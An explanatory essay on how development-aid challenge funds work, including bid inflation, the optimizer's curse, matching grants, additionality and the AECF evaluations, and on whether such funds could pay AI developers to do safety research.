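# Competitive challenge funds for AI safety research: lessons from development aid

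## What a challenge fund is and why it might suit AI safety research

A challenge fund is a pot of public or charitable money for which organisations compete by proposing projects that serve a stated public purpose. The donor, such as a government, aid agency or foundation, names the problem, and the bidders work out how to tackle it. Aid donors have run such funds since the late 1990s. Many of these funds pay companies for work meant to reduce poverty, and are known as enterprise challenge funds. Donors could in principle use the same method to pay AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, to do more safety research. Such research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether through misuse or through pursuing aims their makers did not intend.

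Donors use the label loosely. Copestake and O'Riordan (2015), in *Challenge funds in international development*, tied it to seven features:

1. The money is a grant or subsidy.
2. It passes between legally independent organisations.
3. The donor defines an explicit public purpose.
4. The donor advertises the rules and procedures.
5. Bidders compete for the money.
6. Grantees keep a good deal of freedom over what they propose and how they carry it out.
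7. Donor and grantee share the risk of failure.

The last two features separate a challenge fund from a procurement contract. A donor that knows exactly what it wants can write a specification and hire a supplier to meet it. The supplier then has little freedom and receives no subsidy. A challenge fund makes sense when the bidders know more than the donor about what might work. Copestake and O'Riordan describe the competition as a tournament in which bidders must reveal their thinking to win, so the donor learns something about their ability and motives before it spends anything.

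A prize differs from a challenge fund mainly in when the money is paid. Most challenge funds provide push funding, which pays for work in advance, whereas a prize is pull funding, which rewards success afterwards. *Meeting the challenge* (Brain, Gulrajani and Mitchell, 2014) traces the challenge fund back to the British government's eighteenth-century offer of £20,000 for a way to measure a ship's longitude, but that was really a prize, because it rewarded a method that worked. If a challenge fund pays only for results, the grantee carries the risk until the results arrive, and Brain and colleagues concede that little then distinguishes the fund from a prize.

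Copestake and O'Riordan found that open research grants have all seven features of challenge funds and differ only in their public purpose. When a challenge fund pays for research, even that difference shrinks. Aid practice would add to existing AI safety grants the habits of making companies put in their own money, paying them in stages, and asking what they would have done without the grant.

### One cycle, from the call to the last report

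A round opens with a call for applications, which states the purpose, who may apply and how the judges will choose. The donor usually hires a fund manager, often a consultancy, to run the competition and monitor the grants; 62% of the fifty funds in Copestake and O'Riordan's sample worked this way. A recent call came from AECF, the Nairobi organisation that began as the Africa Enterprise Challenge Fund. AECF's *Nigeria Energy Transition Challenge Fund (ETCF) Programme* (2025) invited clean-energy companies to compete for grants of €100,000 to €800,000 from a €20 million programme with German government money. The call ran from 7 November 2025 to 2 January 2026, and applicants needed two years of continuous operation and audited accounts.

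In the standard version, bidders first send a concept note, an outline of a page or two. The fund manager weeds out the ineligible and the weak and invites the rest to write a full proposal, normally a business plan. This spares both sides the cost of long proposals with no chance. The saving is real, since Pompa (2013), in *Understanding challenge funds*, put the usual success rate at one or two awards for every 50 applications. (AECF now asks for the concept note and business plan together, according to AECF's *Competitions*, and requests a financial model from the shortlist.)

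A panel of outside experts, often including donor representatives, then scores the full proposals against the published criteria. Around the same time, the fund manager carries out due diligence by checking the company's accounts and legal record, and may visit the site. In the first round of a Vietnamese fund that Pompa describes, applications took two months, screening took one month, business plans and due diligence took two months, the panel took two weeks, and contract negotiations took four to six weeks. The whole process took more than six months before any project started.

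The winner must usually contribute some of its own money, an arrangement called a matching grant. Most business-oriented funds expect the company to cover at least half the project's cost. The Nigerian fund requires a match equal to the whole grant, at least 80% of it in cash, so a company that wins €400,000 must put in another €400,000, including at least €320,000 in cash. Donors like to quote the leverage, the ratio of their money to the grantee's, which is typically between 1:1 and 1:4.

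A challenge fund pays its grants in stages. The Nigerian fund pays for household energy projects once someone has verified the results, and for commercial and industrial projects when the company reaches agreed milestones. Small firms struggle to cover their costs until the money arrives, but a large AI developer would have little trouble doing so. The grantee reports progress, typically every quarter, and the fund manager checks evidence such as receipts before asking the donor to release the next instalment. Brain and colleagues put the fund manager's fee at about 20% of the grants for a light-touch service and 30% or more for an involved one.

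### A short history

The modern challenge fund began as a tool of British domestic policy. In the early and mid-1990s the government made localities compete for regeneration money through schemes such as City Challenge and the Single Regeneration Budget. It had previously relied more on measures of need to allocate such money. *Challenge Funds in International Development* (O'Riordan, Copestake and colleagues, 2013) reports, from an earlier review, that 56 government challenge funds were disbursing £3,390 million by 1996/97.

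The UK's Department for International Development (DFID) took the idea abroad. Copestake and O'Riordan mention a business fund as early as 1997/98, but two others became the model for later funds. The Financial Deepening Challenge Fund started in 1999 and aimed to extend financial services to poor people. Brain and colleagues date the Business Linkages Challenge Fund to 2000, and Pompa dates it to 1999. Both were small, with £18.5 million and £14.7 million in grants respectively. DFID wanted companies to be its partners and to contribute money alongside its own. Open competition also helped protect it from accusations that it gave public funds to favoured firms. The Africa Enterprise Challenge Fund (AECF) followed in 2008 with £125 million from several donors, and was still launching new competitions in 2026.

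By 2014 Brain and colleagues had counted roughly £850 million in challenge funds. That figure overstates how much experience there was with funding companies, because it includes £355 million for the Girls' Education Challenge, a schooling programme, and £67 million for civil society groups. Without these, about £430 million remains. Some of that was for health innovation, and some was in funds that were due to run until 2017 and had not yet spent everything. The early evidence on whether the money achieved much was poor.

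### Results chains and additionality

Donors judge a grant using a results chain, which lays out the steps that should lead from money and activities (inputs) to things delivered (outputs), then to changes in people's situation (outcomes) and lasting effects (impact). AECF's *Galvanizing smallholder farmers to access new markets through high quality vegetable seeds* (2022) describes a seed company that makes a good small example.

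Africasia Seed Company in Arusha, Tanzania, sells vegetable seed to smallholders and pays contract farmers (outgrowers) to multiply some of it. AECF gave it a matching grant and technical help. The company used these inputs to run seed trials, demonstration plots and farmer field days. The outputs were a new processing plant and a wider range of seed, with 13 crop species on sale in more than ten regions by 2021. The hoped-for outcome was that smallholders who planted better seed would harvest and earn more, and the hoped-for impact was less rural poverty.

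AECF reports that outgrowers earned US$3,980 per acre of tomato seed, but there were only 95 outgrowers in 2021. Far more farmers buy the seed and grow vegetables to sell, and for them Africasia had sales figures but no system for tracking harvests. The outputs are well documented, but the benefit to farmers that justified spending aid money on a seed company is mostly inferred from sales.

Even a complete chain would not show what would have happened without the grant. A grant's additionality is the difference it made compared with that alternative. The Donor Committee for Enterprise Development (DCED), a forum of aid agencies and foundations, counts a grant as additional if the company would not otherwise have made the investment, or would have made it later, on a smaller scale or with worse results for development.

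AECF's *Seed for impact programme* aimed to reach 50,000 farmers with US$6 million, or $120 a farmer. Suppose the seed companies would have reached 30,000 of those farmers anyway. The programme could still report the same total, but each additional farmer would have cost $300. In the Tanzanian case, Africasia said that several rivals, many of them also AECF grantees, were using a similar business model, so some of its customers might have bought comparable seed elsewhere. In its own passage on additionality, AECF credits the fund with encouraging the company to include more women, whose share among outgrowers rose from 20% to 35%, but does not address whether Africasia would have built the plant anyway.

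Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so DCED's *Demonstrating additionality in working with the private sector* accepts that additionality cannot be proved and offers tests instead. The company should be unable to finance the project itself within a reasonable time, lack the expertise to do it alone, or be unwilling to invest because the costs or risks look higher than the benefits. If it lacks money or skill, the fund manager should check that it cannot get them commercially or from another donor. These are judgements, and companies have every reason to slant them in their own favour. Help can also be useful without being additional. In *Demonstrating Additionality in Private Sector Development Initiatives*, Heinrich (2014) quotes an agroprocessing company in Malawi as saying that it could probably have managed without the donor-funded advice it received, but that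 the advice had definitely been useful.

Rich-country donors report their aid under common OECD rules, and Publish What You Fund's *Making additionality count* (2025) notes that the revised rules on finance for private companies formally require additionality. Leverage is not a substitute for additionality, because pressure to show a high ratio pushes fund managers towards rich companies, which are the most likely to have gone ahead without the fund's money.

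A leading AI developer fails the first two of these tests almost by definition, because it has money and employs many of the people who know how to do the research. The case for giving it a grant must therefore rest entirely on the third test, that the company is able to do the work but doesn't consider it worthwhile.

### Why the public might pay

A company may decline worthwhile work for sound economic reasons, because the public would gain more from it than the company would. Donors included this idea in their own definition of a challenge fund, quoted by Pompa, which refers to social returns that are higher or more assured than the private benefits.

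Suppose a project costs *c*, is worth *b* to the company and is worth *s* to everyone else. The company will do it unaided if *b* is greater than *c*. The public should want it done whenever *b* + *s* is greater than *c*. A fund therefore has something to buy only in the gap, where

*b* < *c* < *b* + *s*,

and the grant has to be at least *c* − *b* to change the company's mind and no more than *s* to be worth paying. Take a project that costs £10 million, is worth £7 million to the developer and £20 million to others. A grant of just over £3 million is enough. If the project were worth £11 million to the developer, any grant at all would be a gift.

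The same example shows a limit of matching grants. Under a one-to-one match, the donor pays £5 million of the £10 million, and the developer accepts if the work is worth more than £5 million to it. If the research is worth only £2 million to the developer, it won't be done, even if the public would gain a lot from it. So a fixed match suits projects the developer would almost fund alone, and the donor would have to pay most of the cost of research that mostly benefits other people. Aid donors seem to have reached a similar view. Among the funds with data in Copestake and O'Riordan's sample, most enterprise funds shared costs with the grantee, while most funds for social and civic goals paid the full cost.

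Two arguments suggest that much safety research falls in the gap. First, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI systems fall on third parties, and that companies have weaker reasons to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Second, once a developer publishes a way to detect that a model is deceiving its supervisors, every competitor can use it without paying for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that such spillovers, together with large upfront fixed costs, probably leave exploratory safety research in short supply, and calls public grants essential. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be shut out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether and how that idea applies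 to AI safety as a whole. The idea fits published research fairly closely, but it fits less well when a developer keeps a method to itself.

The argument does not apply to all safety work. Developers have their own reasons to invest, and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged that damage to user trust and reputation might outweigh the short-term pressure to cut corners. It also noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) formally models one such incentive. Businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the developer invests in safety to earn the higher fee. If that is roughly right, a grant for the kind of reliability that customers notice and pay for would add very little. Grants are better suited to problems that customers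 cannot see or that harm people who are not customers, and to methods that rivals would copy.

In the same model, audits and fines also raise spending on safety. They need no extra public funds, but they cut the profits from using AI and might slow its adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, at the public's expense. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a known standard, but much of safety research is a search for methods that nobody has yet. A challenge fund suits this search because developers are well placed to judge which leads are promising.

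Copestake and O'Riordan also warn that challenge funds lose some of their advantage over other ways of giving money when donor and grantee have different goals or the outcome is hard to measure, because the donor has to spend more on monitoring. The funds work most cheaply when both sides want the same thing and the result is easy to check, as when a small business grows and hires people. A fund for AI developers would have both problems from the start. It would be paying companies for work they had judged not worth doing, and the outcome would be much harder to count than farmers or jobs. It is therefore an open question whether competition and payment for outcomes can buy safety research that developers would not otherwise do.

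## How competition for grants shapes what bidders propose and promise

A panel that awards challenge fund grants compares forecasts rather than results, such as how many farmers a seed company will reach or how often a new method will detect an AI model deceiving its supervisors. The bidder with the highest forecast tends to win, and that forecast is usually too high, even when every bidder is honest.

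### Why the winning forecast disappoints

Suppose ten bidders propose projects whose true impacts have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 10, in whatever units the fund uses. Nobody knows the true impacts yet, so each bidder submits its best honest forecast. The forecast errors also have a standard deviation of 10. Each forecast is as likely to be too low as too high, and its error is unrelated to the project's true impact.

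If impacts and errors both follow a bell curve, each with a standard deviation of 10, the forecasts have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The highest of ten such forecasts is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 22, above the mean. Real differences and errors contribute equally to the spread of the forecasts, so the winner's true impact is on average only about 11 above the mean. The other 11 is forecasting error, which occurs even when every bidder is honest.

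The fund was still right to hold a competition, because a winner drawn by lot would on average have been no better than the mean. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that a decision can be sound even when the estimate attached to it is too high. With perfect foresight, the fund would have found a project about 15 above the mean. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes two gaps. The first, 11 here, is the difference between the winner's estimated value and its true value. The second, about 6, is the difference between the winner's estimated value and the best true value on offer. A donor that has to account for its grants should worry about the first gap.

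When a call attracts more bidders, the winning project is better but falls further short of its forecast. With fifty bidders instead of ten, the top forecast is about 32 above the mean, and that project's true impact is about 16 above it.

The term "optimizer's curse" comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If three options have the same true value, the estimate for the apparent winner exceeds the truth by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With thirty options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the excess is about two standard deviations. It shrinks as the true values move apart, because the option that is truly best then tends to win. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed a simulation error that had made the excess appear to shrink too quickly. When the true values are one standard deviation apart,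 the excess is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first reported. The problem is therefore worst when the projects are about equally good and the forecasts are poor, which fairly describes many competitions for research money.

Differences in the reliability of forecasts can also lead the fund to choose the wrong project. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is very accurate. The other nine are unreliable, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the highest label gets about five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds. A fund that ranks bids on their headline numbers is similarly biased towards vague and speculative proposals, unless it marks down each forecast according to how unreliable it is.

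The example so far has assumed that all bidders are honest. If they all padded their forecasts by the same amount, the ranking would not change and the fund could discount the total forecast impact. But some bidders pad more than others. Suppose that padding in the ten-bidder example also varies with a standard deviation of 10, and that good projects are padded no more or less than bad ones. The top bid is now about 27 above the average bid, but the project's true impact is only about 9 above average. The winner's padding is also about 9 above average, so the competition selects for exaggeration as strongly as for merit. Honest bidders therefore lose grants, which gives them a reason to pad if they apply again.

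Companies and others competed for money from the Regional Growth Fund with projects to create or protect jobs in England. The National Audit Office's *The Regional Growth Fund* (2012) reports that the winning bidders in the first two rounds, which allocated £1.4 billion, forecast 328,000 jobs over the lifetime of their projects. Officials expected to write 117,000 full-time jobs into the final offer letters. Government analysts thought that 41,000 of the jobs, one in eight of the bidders' total, would be additional, meaning that they would not have existed without the fund. The three figures count different things, so the gap does not measure dishonesty, but it makes a large difference to the cost per job. The bidders' forecast implies about £4,300 per job, while the auditors put the cost of an additional job at £33,000.

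### How the size of the budget affects effort

Donors hope that competition will also make bidders work harder on their proposals. *A Model of Challenge Funds* (Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton, 2021) uses game theory to work out when it does. The model leaves out lying, since the fund can see exactly how likely each proposal is to succeed, and varies only how much work bidders put in.

Each bidder starts with an idea of quality *r*, which is the probability that the idea has any potential at all. The bidder then decides how much to invest in developing it. An investment that costs *q*² gives a promising idea the probability *q* of working, so the proposal as a whole succeeds with probability *P* = *rq*. A grant is worth 1 to the bidder whether or not the project works. The fund can pay for a share *s* of all projects and cares only about the number of successes. It may also test the proposals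 before it decides. A good project always passes the test, and a more rigorous test exposes more of the bad ones. (For the mathematics to come out neatly, *r*² is spread evenly between 0 and 1.)

Bidders adjust their effort to what it takes to win, so more money or better tests can have surprising results. Either would always help if bidders could not change their proposals.

Without tests, the fund takes the proposals with the highest *P*. A bidder gains nothing by exceeding the level it needs to win, so everyone who competes stops at the same level and the others invest nothing. The winners are the share *s* with the best ideas, and the weakest of them has *r*² = 1 − *s*. Competition pushes up the required level until this last bidder spends the whole value of the grant on preparing its proposal. Since *q* = *P*/*r*, its cost is *P*²/(1 − *s*). Setting that equal to 1 gives *P* = √(1 −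 *s*), and the number of successes, as a share of all projects, is

*s*√(1 − *s*).

The fund gets the most successes when *s* is 2/3. Beyond that point, each extra grant reduces bidders' effort so much that the number of successes falls.

With perfect tests, the fund knows which projects would succeed. Suppose a bidder with a good project wins a grant with probability *f*, and a bidder with a bad one wins nothing. The bidder chooses *P* to maximize *fP* minus the cost *P*²/*r*², which gives *P* = *fr*²/2. The average of *r*² is 1/2, so a share *f*/4 of all projects are good, which is at most a quarter. As long as *s* is 1/4 or less, there are enough good projects to use up the budget, so every grant goes to a success and the number of successes is *s*.

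When *s* is above 1/4, the fund has more grants to give than there are good projects. Boleslavsky and colleagues assume that the fund spends the rest of its budget on projects that the tests have shown to be failures. Bidders foresee this and work less, and the number of successes falls to (1 − √*s*)/2.

| Share of projects funded (*s*) | Successes without tests | Successes with perfect tests |
|---|---|---|
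| 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.217 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 | 0.385 | 0.092 |

Perfect tests do better when *s* is below about 0.278 and worse when it is higher. Boleslavsky and colleagues conclude that rigorous testing can backfire when money is plentiful, and that a bigger budget can buy less.

The collapse in the bottom row depends on the assumption that the fund must spend all its money. When *s* is 2/3, a bidder whose project has failed a perfect test still has a 63% chance of a grant, and 86% of all grants go to projects that failed. Few donors would knowingly do this, although the pressure to spend is real. Copestake and O'Riordan mention fast disbursement among the reasons donors may have for choosing a challenge fund. If the fund may keep what it cannot usefully spend, every bidder with a good project wins, nobody else does, and perfect tests yield 0.25 for every *s* above 1/4.

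More money then neither helps nor hurts under perfect tests. Boleslavsky and colleagues say that their main qualitative results survive this change, and the comparison between testing and not testing does. With *s* at 2/3, the competition still produces 0.385 successes without testing and 0.25 with it, and the untested competition stays ahead for any *s* between about 0.30 and 0.93. A bidder facing a fixed bar gets nothing for falling just short, so it invests enough to clear the bar. Under a perfect test, a half-developed project still has some chance of turning out well, and many bidders settle for that.

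But the fund without tests makes about three additional grants for each additional success. It makes 0.667 grants to get 0.385 successes, while the fund with perfect tests makes 0.25 grants, all of which succeed. Boleslavsky and colleagues can ignore this difference because they assume that even a failed project benefits society enough to cover its cost. If failures are worth nothing, dropping the tests makes sense only when one success is worth more than about three grants.

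### Why bidders choose weak tests

Bidders often supply their own evidence, such as a pilot study they designed themselves. In Boleslavsky and colleagues' model, bidders pick the weakest test that still lets them win.

With *s* = 2/3, as before, the fund supports any project it believes has at least a 58% chance of success. A bidder whose proposal has a 30% chance needs a good test result to reach that threshold. With a perfect test, it would pass 30% of the time. With a test that catches only 69% of bad projects, it would pass 52% of the time, and a pass would still raise the fund's belief to 58%. An even weaker test would be easier to pass, but passing it would not convince the fund, so the bidder chooses a test that is just rigorous enough. The third of bidders with the best ideas invest enough to reach 58% without a test, and choose not to have one.

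Boleslavsky and colleagues conclude that letting bidders choose their own tests leads to exactly as many successes as having no tests, whatever the budget. But their proof requires some bidders to have ideas so good that they can skip the test, and under their assumptions such bidders exist only if the fund can support at least half of all projects. When money is scarcer, the same reasoning implies that self-chosen tests increase the number of successes. More bidders could pass a weak test than there are grants, so they have to compete on the strength of their evidence. Once the fund can support no more than a quarter of projects, only a perfect test is good enough.

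The number of bidders for each grant therefore matters a lot. Pompa's usual rate of one or two awards for every 50 applications puts *s* between 0.02 and 0.04. At that level, good tests help in every version of the model, and bidders have reason to submit to them. A fund for leading AI developers would have only a handful of possible bidders. If it paid three out of five, *s* would be 0.6, and each developer could expect to win with an undemanding evaluation of its own design. The model describes a very large number of small bidders, so its exact figures don't apply to five companies that know each other well. But it probably still holds that a donor that needs most of the bidders to take part can't threaten to turn them away.

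### Promises after the award

Donors publicly justify a grant with the same forecast that helped the bidder win it. David Elliott argues in *Exploding the myth of Challenge Funds* (2013) that this is why nobody corrects the forecast. Elliott, a development consultant, had managed one challenge fund, evaluated several and designed a couple.

Bidders state their expected impact in their proposals, and the panel chooses winners partly on that basis. The donor then announces the winners at a public event with senior people from industry and government. By this point, in Elliott's word, the promises have been "sold". If a project later falls short, the fund manager would have to admit its due diligence was weak. The donor official in charge, who has already reported the expected results to ministers, would have to admit they were too optimistic. The grantee has no reason to volunteer the bad news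 either. Elliott says funds therefore often go on reporting the anticipated results.

He presents this as his opinion, based on experience, and gives no count of how often it happens. The selection effect makes his argument stronger than he seems to realise. In the ten-bidder example, even a fund manager who chose as well as anyone could would have to report only half of the promised lead, which would look like failure to a minister or a journalist. Honest reporting would therefore carry a penalty even when nobody had done anything wrong, and the simplest way to avoid it is to keep quoting the forecast.

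The British government did this with the Regional Growth Fund. The auditors had attributed the figure of 328,000 jobs to the bidders and said that the projects "could" create or protect them. Vince Cable, the minister responsible, responded that the report showed the fund was "set to create and protect" 328,000 jobs (WiredGov, 2012). In the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Business Secretary Vince Cable and Lord Heseltine comment*, Lord Heseltine, who chaired the fund's advisory panel, said that the report clearly stated that companies such as Bentley and Haribo would create or protect all of these jobs, and that the awards were conditional on the benefits. But officials expected the offer letters to cover only 117,000 jobs. In the published extracts, neither man dwelt on the 41,000 additional jobs, the best measure of what taxpayers got for their money.

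In the Springfield Centre's *Give enterprise challenge funds a chance*, Elliott later quoted a complaint by Robin Davies, an aid researcher at the Australian National University, about a fund called SEED Pacific. The Australian government presented it as a new venture and gave it $20 million over three years, more than twice the size of an earlier fund's Pacific arm. According to Davies, neither the announcement nor the tender documents mentioned that earlier fund, although evaluators had studied it unusually thoroughly. Elliott concluded that political motives will always override technical ones. "Always" is too strong, but a donor that forgets its last fund can more easily believe the forecasts for the next one.

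### How bidders can inflate their own contribution

A matching requirement should discourage exaggeration, because a company that doubts its own forecast will hesitate to put money behind it. This works only if the company contributes money it would not have spent otherwise. But some funds accept contributions in kind, such as staff time or equipment. Elliott thought that only a tiny part of what grantees counted as investment was real investment. Most of the rest was in kind or working capital, the money a business needs for daily operations anyway.

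Suppose a company wins a £1 million grant and reports a matching contribution of £1 million. The match consists of £400,000 in salaries for people it already employs, £300,000 for the use of equipment it already owns, and £300,000 in new cash. The fund will report leverage of 1:1, but the grant has brought in only 30p of new money for each pound. An AI developer would have even more room for this kind of accounting, because it could value the computing time it contributes at the price it charges customers, which may be well above its own cost.

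Keeler (2012) concedes part of the problem in *Challenge funds as private sector development tools*, even though she wrote it for KPMG, the consultancy that then managed AECF. She admits that it can be "quite tricky" to define what counts as matching money, and that the rule may exclude good applicants who lack capital. She also notes that the Girls' Education Challenge was dropping the requirement. The Nigerian energy fund requires 80% of the match to be cash, which closes one loophole, but a company can still offer cash that its board had already approved for the same work.

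The problem gets worse when the fund uses leverage to choose between bids. A large company might offer £4 for every pound of grant, on a project it plans to carry out anyway, while a small company offers £1 for every pound, on a project it will drop if it does not win. A panel that scores leverage would favour the large company, even though a grant to that company would produce no additional investment. A grant to the small company would produce £2 of investment for each £1 of public money.

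Brain and colleagues call it a paradox that the matching rule can keep out the firms most in need of a grant. They report that small grants to less established firms generally show clearer additionality. But fund managers have several reasons to prefer large companies. A small grant often costs as much to administer as a large one, and donors press fund managers to show quick results, keep failures to a reasonable level and charge low fees, which is easier with large companies. In a fund for AI developers, every serious bidder would be rich and could afford to offer a high leverage ratio on a project it already planned, so leverage would be a very poor guide to which of them needed the grant.

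### Repeat winners, favouritism and corruption

Organisations that are skilled at writing winning proposals tend to keep applying for grants. Elliott says that most of the grantees he had interviewed either lived from grant to grant or hoped to. Such companies also have a reason to praise the fund when an evaluator asks whether the grant made a difference. This bias affects the easiest to claim of the several kinds of additionality that Elliott distinguishes. Copestake and O'Riordan cite other researchers' warnings that past winners of business research subsidies can enjoy a "halo" that helps them win again, and that a fund that does not keep advertising may end up serving a small circle of companies more interested in the subsidy than in innovation. Inviting only previous winners saves on selection costs but narrows the range of ideas.

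Copestake and O'Riordan point out that subsidies also attract opportunistic bids from newcomers that no one else will fund. These bids are hard to screen out because a fund is supposed to look for projects that cannot get money elsewhere, a requirement known as additionality. The fund cannot tell from a bank's rejection alone whether a project is bad or whether the bank turned it down because most of the benefits go to the public, in which case the fund should want it.

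Outright corruption is also possible. *Assessing corruption risks in challenge funds*, from U4, an anti-corruption resource centre that advises aid agencies, describes the risks at each stage. Whoever designs the call can write the criteria to fit a particular organisation, or tell a favoured bidder about them early. A committee can advertise the call narrowly or set a very short deadline, so that only a few insiders are ready. During selection, officials may favour relatives, political allies or people who pay them. The fund manager is in an especially delicate position because it knows the scoring in detail and often helps applicants improve their bids. After the award, it also helps negotiate the budget and milestones, and judges requests to change them.

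U4 thinks that conflicts of interest and favouritism among decision-makers may be a greater threat to challenge funds than fraud or bribery. If so, the usual financial audits will miss much of the problem, because a grantee chosen for the wrong reasons can still account properly for its spending. U4 mostly lists what could go wrong, and draws much of the list from research on public procurement, so the list is weak evidence of how common these abuses are in challenge funds. The one large set of cases that U4 cites counts against this view. Norway's foreign ministry had recorded 900 financial irregularities among its partners since 2007, and most involved misuse of grant money, typically embezzlement. But those records cover far more than challenge funds, and an audit office is more likely to detect embezzlement than favouritism.

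U4 adds that highly specialised fields carry extra risk because they have few possible applicants and are hard for outsiders to oversee. AI safety is such a field, and many of the people best able to judge a developer's proposal have probably worked for one of the bidders or want to. A strict ban on such links might leave the fund without competent judges, but disclosure alone would not remove the conflicts of interest.

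### What competition does well

Grants made without competition are open to most of these abuses too, and often to worse ones. A donor that picks its partners privately still relies on forecasts, and outsiders have no published criteria for checking its choice. Brain and colleagues note that the donor in a challenge fund often has only a minority vote on awards. This makes it harder for an official to steer money to a friend.

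Competition can also bring out ideas the donor would not have had, as Keeler argues in defence of challenge funds. KPMG earned fees from running such a fund, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. However, a donor that lacks the bidders' knowledge will also struggle to tell a good forecast from an inflated one.

There is some evidence that panels can pick the better bids. The auditors of the Regional Growth Fund concluded that the selected schemes should deliver jobs at a lower cost to taxpayers than the rejected ones. The National Audit Office's *Progress report on the Regional Growth Fund* (2014) repeats that finding along with the auditors' main criticism, that a significant part of the money had gone to schemes offering relatively few jobs for their public cost. The competition ranked the bids in roughly the right order, and the fund then supported too many of the lower-ranked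 ones. This fits the ten-bidder example, in which the ranking is useful although the numbers are too high. But the auditors, like the panels, relied on expected jobs, because the projects had barely begun.

Davies and his colleague Kerri Elgar trace many of the failings to donors who were confused about what they wanted from the companies. *Giving enterprise challenge funds a fighting chance* (Development Policy Centre, 2014) sets out their view that such funds could in principle have large impacts, and mentions M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, which had some help from a British-backed challenge fund. Clearer objectives would help a panel to compare bids. But they would also make it easier for bidders to see which number to inflate, as do the published criteria that protect the fund against favouritism.

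Competition may add less to research than its supporters expect. Copestake and O'Riordan cite Huffman and Evenson's comparison of public funding for agricultural research across American states. States funded through competitive grants did not achieve more innovation, measured by crop yields, than states funded by a stable formula. This is weak evidence against competition, because the states may differ in many other ways that affect their harvests. But it suggests that a steady budget can sometimes support research as well as a contest can, without the cost of preparing losing bids.

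## What evaluations of donor challenge funds found

An evaluation of the Africa Enterprise Challenge Fund (AECF) shows what became of the forecasts that won grants. The fund's donors paid Ecorys, a Dutch consultancy, and its partner Carnegie Consult to visit a sample of the companies. The evaluators' findings, the fund manager's objections and the management's reply are all public. When the evaluators reported in August 2015, KPMG still managed the fund, which had approved 202 projects and committed $148.6 million, about half as grants and the rest as interest-free loans that fell due only if the project made enough money.

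### How the evaluators worked

Ecorys' *Evaluation Management Unit (EMU) for the Africa Enterprise Challenge Fund* (2015) rests mainly on 31 case studies in six countries. Ecorys picked the projects at random, within quotas for each country and each "window" (a separate competition with its own theme or region). It left out projects that had stopped or barely begun. Six of the projects it drew were in trouble or did not respond, and Ecorys replaced them with similar ones on the advice of the fund manager, KPMG. Ecorys acknowledged that studying only active projects may have made the fund look better than it was. KPMG therefore influenced which projects were used to evaluate its own work, and the results were poor even though the sample favoured the fund.

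The evaluators spent two or three days on each project and spoke to between five and just over fifty beneficiaries, using contacts the companies supplied. They had no control group of similar farmers outside the project and instead used contribution analysis, which involves tracing the expected steps from grant to benefit and considering what else could explain each change. A separate online survey brought 118 responses, 86 from grantees and 32 from unsuccessful applicants.

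### Few projects met their forecasts

Ecorys scored each project from 1 to 4 on how fully it had carried out its approved plan and met its forecasts for turnover and households reached. About half scored 3 or 4, and only two fully met expectations. Four projects reached at least as many households as they had forecast, and another four reached more than half the forecast number. Three projects delivered the total financial benefit promised in their business plans, and 21 delivered less than half.

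Many of the plans had assumed that every farmer who received advice would follow it and profit. Some farmers who had their soil tested could not buy the fertiliser they turned out to need, yet the company's plan counted all its clients as beneficiaries. Other projects suffered from weak management, neglected marketing or late permits. Ecorys also suspected that in some cases contract farming with the poorest farmers had never been likely to be profitable, and that the company had taken it on temporarily to get the grant. KPMG strongly disagreed and complained that Ecorys had offered no evidence. The objection is fair, because Ecorys kept its case studies confidential and did not even use coded references that would have let readers connect a criticism to a case.

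AECF's *Fund Manager’s Response to the MTE Final Report* (2015) sets out KPMG's main objection, which was that Ecorys had judged the portfolio as a collection of separate projects, although a few big successes usually produce most of a fund's benefit. According to KPMG, nobody had meant to hold companies to their own forecasts, which were "known to be over-estimates", and every funding window had exceeded the impact targets that donors had set for it.

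This is a good argument against average scores, which give a project that reaches 500 households the same weight as one that reaches 500,000. A random sample of 31 of the roughly 180 projects would also miss the fund's biggest success five times out of six. But if a few successes account for most of the total, the total is only as reliable as the measurement of those few, and AECF estimated the largest from television audiences.

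If the forecasts were over-estimates, they may also have distorted the fund's choice of winners. Ecorys worried that inflated bids had pushed out better ones with more realistic numbers. KPMG replied that it made its own estimate, typically lower than the company's, and that the selection used both. That should have reduced the problem, but KPMG described taking an independent view of the outreach figures as a feature of recent windows, so earlier ones may not have had this check.

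The fund manager added that donors had accepted a 30% failure rate when they set the fund up. Ecorys found that 16% of the projects contracted by January 2014 had stopped or were about to, and another 6% had withdrawn, so AECF was within its limit. But a project can survive and still miss most of its targets. *Challenge Funds to Overcome Barriers to Private Sector Growth*, a guidance note from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), suggests that a fund might realistically expect 30% of projects to meet or exceed their objectives, 40% to meet most of them and 30% to meet few. Only about half of the sampled AECF projects were doing acceptably, or about 40% if the stopped and withdrawn projects are included. However, many projects were young, and Ecorys expected about a third of its cases to improve soon. It was due to return for a final evaluation in 2017 or 2018.

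KPMG treated the high chance of failure as a sign that the grants were additional, since companies avoid risky projects unless someone shares the risk. Some of the failed projects may well have been too risky for companies to try alone. But projects also fail because they are badly planned, and that kind of failure doesn't show whether the company would have tried the project with its own money.

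### Three kinds of additionality

Evaluators of business subsidies often separate three kinds of additionality. Input additionality is the extra money or effort that goes into a project because of the grant. Output additionality is the extra result, such as a larger harvest. Behavioural additionality is a change in how the company acts, as when a seed firm keeps training smallholders after the grant ends. Heinrich calls the extra results "development additionality" and mentions behavioural change as a finer category.

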